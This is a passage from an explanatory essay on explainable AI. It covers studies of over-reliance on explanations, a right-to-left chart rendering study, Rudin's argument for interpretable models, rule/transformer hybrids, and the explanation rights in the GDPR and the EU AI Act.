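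In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 306 people assessed loan applications with help from an AI. Some had a dashboard of explanations or could ask for explanations in a chat. Both improved people's understanding and trust, but also led them to rely on the AI too much. Participants who trusted the AI more agreed with it more often. They were better at accepting its correct advice (relative AI reliance) but worse at rejecting its wrong advice (relative self-reliance).

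These are correlations, and they partly reflect the participants' own attitudes, since people inclined to trust machines in general also tended to over-rely on this AI. Participants who correctly understood which features mattered to the AI were more accurate when they initially disagreed with it. But even they were less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

Explanations sometimes improve decisions. In *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave factory workers and radiologists heatmaps showing which parts of an image had influenced the AI. Compared with the AI's output alone, the heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points for the factory workers, who were looking for faulty electronic products, and by 4.7 points for the radiologists.

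This is probably because these experts could check the highlighted spot for a defect themselves, whereas someone reading a loan application can't check whether the applicant will repay. Aviation reports are closer to the factory case. If the display highlights "smoke" within its full sentence, an analyst can see that the sentence reads "no smoke in the cockpit", which a bar chart of isolated words would not show.

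A builder can expect explanations to raise trust but has to test whether they improve decisions. The simplest test is to include some wrong labels on purpose and count how many of them analysts accept under each display. If the acceptance rate rises from 40% under one display to 70% under another, about 42 wrong labels per display give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Waiting for natural errors would be slow, because a classifier that is right 95% of the time would take about 840 reports to produce 42 errors.

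The same test should cover rule traces. The lymphedema survey measured how useful people found the raw rules, but not whether the rules improved their decisions. A trace may be especially persuasive because it is exact, even when the rule has fired on a negated word.

### Correct scores that nobody can read

A display can fail even earlier if the reader can't make out the words. In September 2026, *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* reported on SHAP and LIME charts in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which are read from right to left. The scores were correct, but Matplotlib, which drew the charts, put the letters in the wrong order and, in Arabic-based scripts, separated letters that should join.

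The researchers drew 200 feature words in each language as they would appear on a chart, then used text-recognition software to read them back. The character error rate is the number of single-character corrections needed to recover the original word, divided by its length. A rate of 0 means the word was read perfectly, and a rate near 1 means almost none of it was read correctly. The "workaround" is a fix many programmers already use, SHAP-RTL is the researchers' own software, and the last column is a reference test with larger text.

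| Language | Default | Workaround | SHAP-RTL | Larger text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.236 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.361 | 0.374 |

The workaround replaces each letter with a special character for its joined shape and then reverses the order. It fails for Urdu because fonts for Nastaliq, the sloping style in which people usually write the language, often lack those characters.

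A version of Matplotlib released in June 2026 fixed the default display of Arabic and Persian. But it also reverses text that has already gone through the workaround, in all four languages and without an error message, so updating could make a readable chart unreadable.

These rates measure how well software, rather than people, can read the text. The remaining errors for Urdu and Hebrew may come mostly from the recognition software, since it did no better on the larger text. The classifiers were simple word-count models, but this hardly matters because Matplotlib draws a label the same way whichever model produced the score. The results apply only to charts because web browsers use different software to draw highlighted text.

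SHAP-RTL draws each label as an image, so blind users' screen readers can't read it aloud. With any software, a fluent reader should check a few charts before analysts use them, and again after each update.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2019) would avoid most of these problems by not using a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that decisions about matters such as bail or medical treatment should come from models people can read directly.

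An explanation that matched the model on every input would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation agrees with the model on 90% of inputs, a person affected by the model's decision can't tell whether their case is in the other 10%.

Rudin also argues that readable models can be as accurate as others, at least on tables of meaningful features. For example, a model that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested, using three short rules about age, sex and previous offences, is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts that can draw on more than 100 pieces of information. Rudin expects such cases to be common because a dataset often allows many models of nearly equal accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Simple models also make mistakes in the data easier to catch, because a defendant can check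 three facts against a court record but may not notice a typing error among 100 inputs to a secret formula.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require anyone who sells a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

One reply is that text is different because single words are poor features. In the food-labelling tests by Fauzan and colleagues, DistilBERT was clearly more accurate than any classifier based only on word counts, but logistic regression slightly outperformed it when given the rule features as well as word counts. This supports Rudin's view that good features can make a complex model unnecessary, although the rules also produced the dataset's labels. Rudin's weaker proposal is easy to follow here, since a builder who runs the comparisons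 described earlier will already have the figures.

Readable models don't necessarily help their users. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 3,800 people. In most of the experiments, participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw a simple model with its weights predicted its output better than those who saw a black box. But they were no better at following the model when it was right, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information.

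This weakens the case for showing every user how the model works, but not the case for using a model that someone can inspect. Rudin's argument is strongest for regulators and for lawyers challenging a decision, who have more time than a person estimating a price and want to know whether the procedure was sound.

### When rules decide only some cases

A hybrid in which rules override the transformer meets Rudin's standard only for the decisions the rules make. In the RuleChef experiment, the rules would have decided less than two thirds of the bank queries. The transformer would have decided the rest without giving an exact reason, and those probably would have included most of the difficult queries.

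Overall coverage can also hide who receives a reason. Suppose a lender's rules decide 600 of 1,000 applications, approving 590 and refusing 10, and the classifier refuses another 90. The lender could truthfully advertise 60% coverage, but 90 of the 100 refused applicants, who have the most reason to ask for an explanation, would get only an attribution instead of a rule trace.

A better design for such decisions lets only the rules refuse an application, so every automatic refusal has an exact reason. The transformer can approve an application or send it to a person. This takes more staff time, and the reviewers may simply follow the transformer's score if they can see it. It also doesn't fully satisfy Rudin, because an unreadable model still determines who avoids review. In hybrids that use a weighted vote or rule features, the decision depends partly on the transformer even when a rule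 fires, so they don't meet the standard.

### What EU law asks for

Two EU laws give people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. Neither is likely to apply to sorting aviation reports, since that doesn't decide anything about a person, but both matter for classifiers that help assess loan or job applications.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision that significantly affects them rests solely on automated processing. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Having a person make the final decision therefore doesn't always remove the duty to provide this information.

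The Court explained what the information must contain in its judgment of 27 February 2025 on Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. According to the judgment, Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting. The score it disclosed indicated very good credit, but the profiling had treated CK as not creditworthy, which made the explanation what Jacovi and Goldberg call unfaithful.

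An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the firm to disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores from the surrounding 12 months, so that CK could check the information.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment, a company that assesses a person's credit automatically must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person understands which of their data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell them how far a change in those data would have led to a different result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over an algorithm is not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority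 or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The second right is in the EU AI Act. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes.

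Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. But the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define which Annex III systems are high-risk to 2 December 2027. Until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, so Article 86 has no practical effect, as the European Commission had explained in slides on its draft, included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025).

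The same regulation exempts high-risk systems already in use before that date unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. According to an opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, the practical impact of Article 86 may be limited because it overlaps with the GDPR right.

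### Whether an attribution chart is enough

An attribution chart alone would probably satisfy neither law. It isn't irrelevant, because the Austrian court had specifically asked whether a company must disclose how much each variable influenced the score. But a chart covers only part of what each text requires:

| Requirement | What a SHAP or LIME chart gives | What the organisation must add |
|---|---|---|
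| GDPR: which personal data it used | The highest-scoring features | Other data it used, including any that the chart leaves out |
| GDPR: how it used them | A score for each feature | The rules, the order in which they run, and the threshold |
| GDPR: what change would alter the result (suggested by the Court) | No reliable answer | Results from rerunning the system on changed data |
| AI Act: the system's role | Nothing | Who made the decision and how much the output counted |
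| AI Act: the main elements of the decision | Possibly some of them | Any other evidence or reasons behind the decision |

The third row follows from the limits in the previous section, since changing two features with identical SHAP values can affect the prediction differently. The Court's phrase "actually applied" also makes faithfulness a legal concern. If a rule determined the decision, a chart of the transformer's word scores would misdescribe the procedure.

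A rule trace comes closer, because it identifies the condition that decided the case. It still needs translating into plain language, and a printout of every rule in the system would probably fail for the same reason as a bare algorithm. A trace also does not show by itself what would have changed the result.

Suppose a lender automatically refuses anyone with two or more unpaid bills in the past 90 days, and uses a transformer that reads bank transactions to decide the other applications. An applicant with two unpaid bills gets a letter that correctly cites the rule. The applicant may conclude that paying one of the bills on time would have secured the loan. To check, the lender has to rerun the whole system with that bill entered as paid on time. If the transformer then refuses the application, the lender should say so in the letter.
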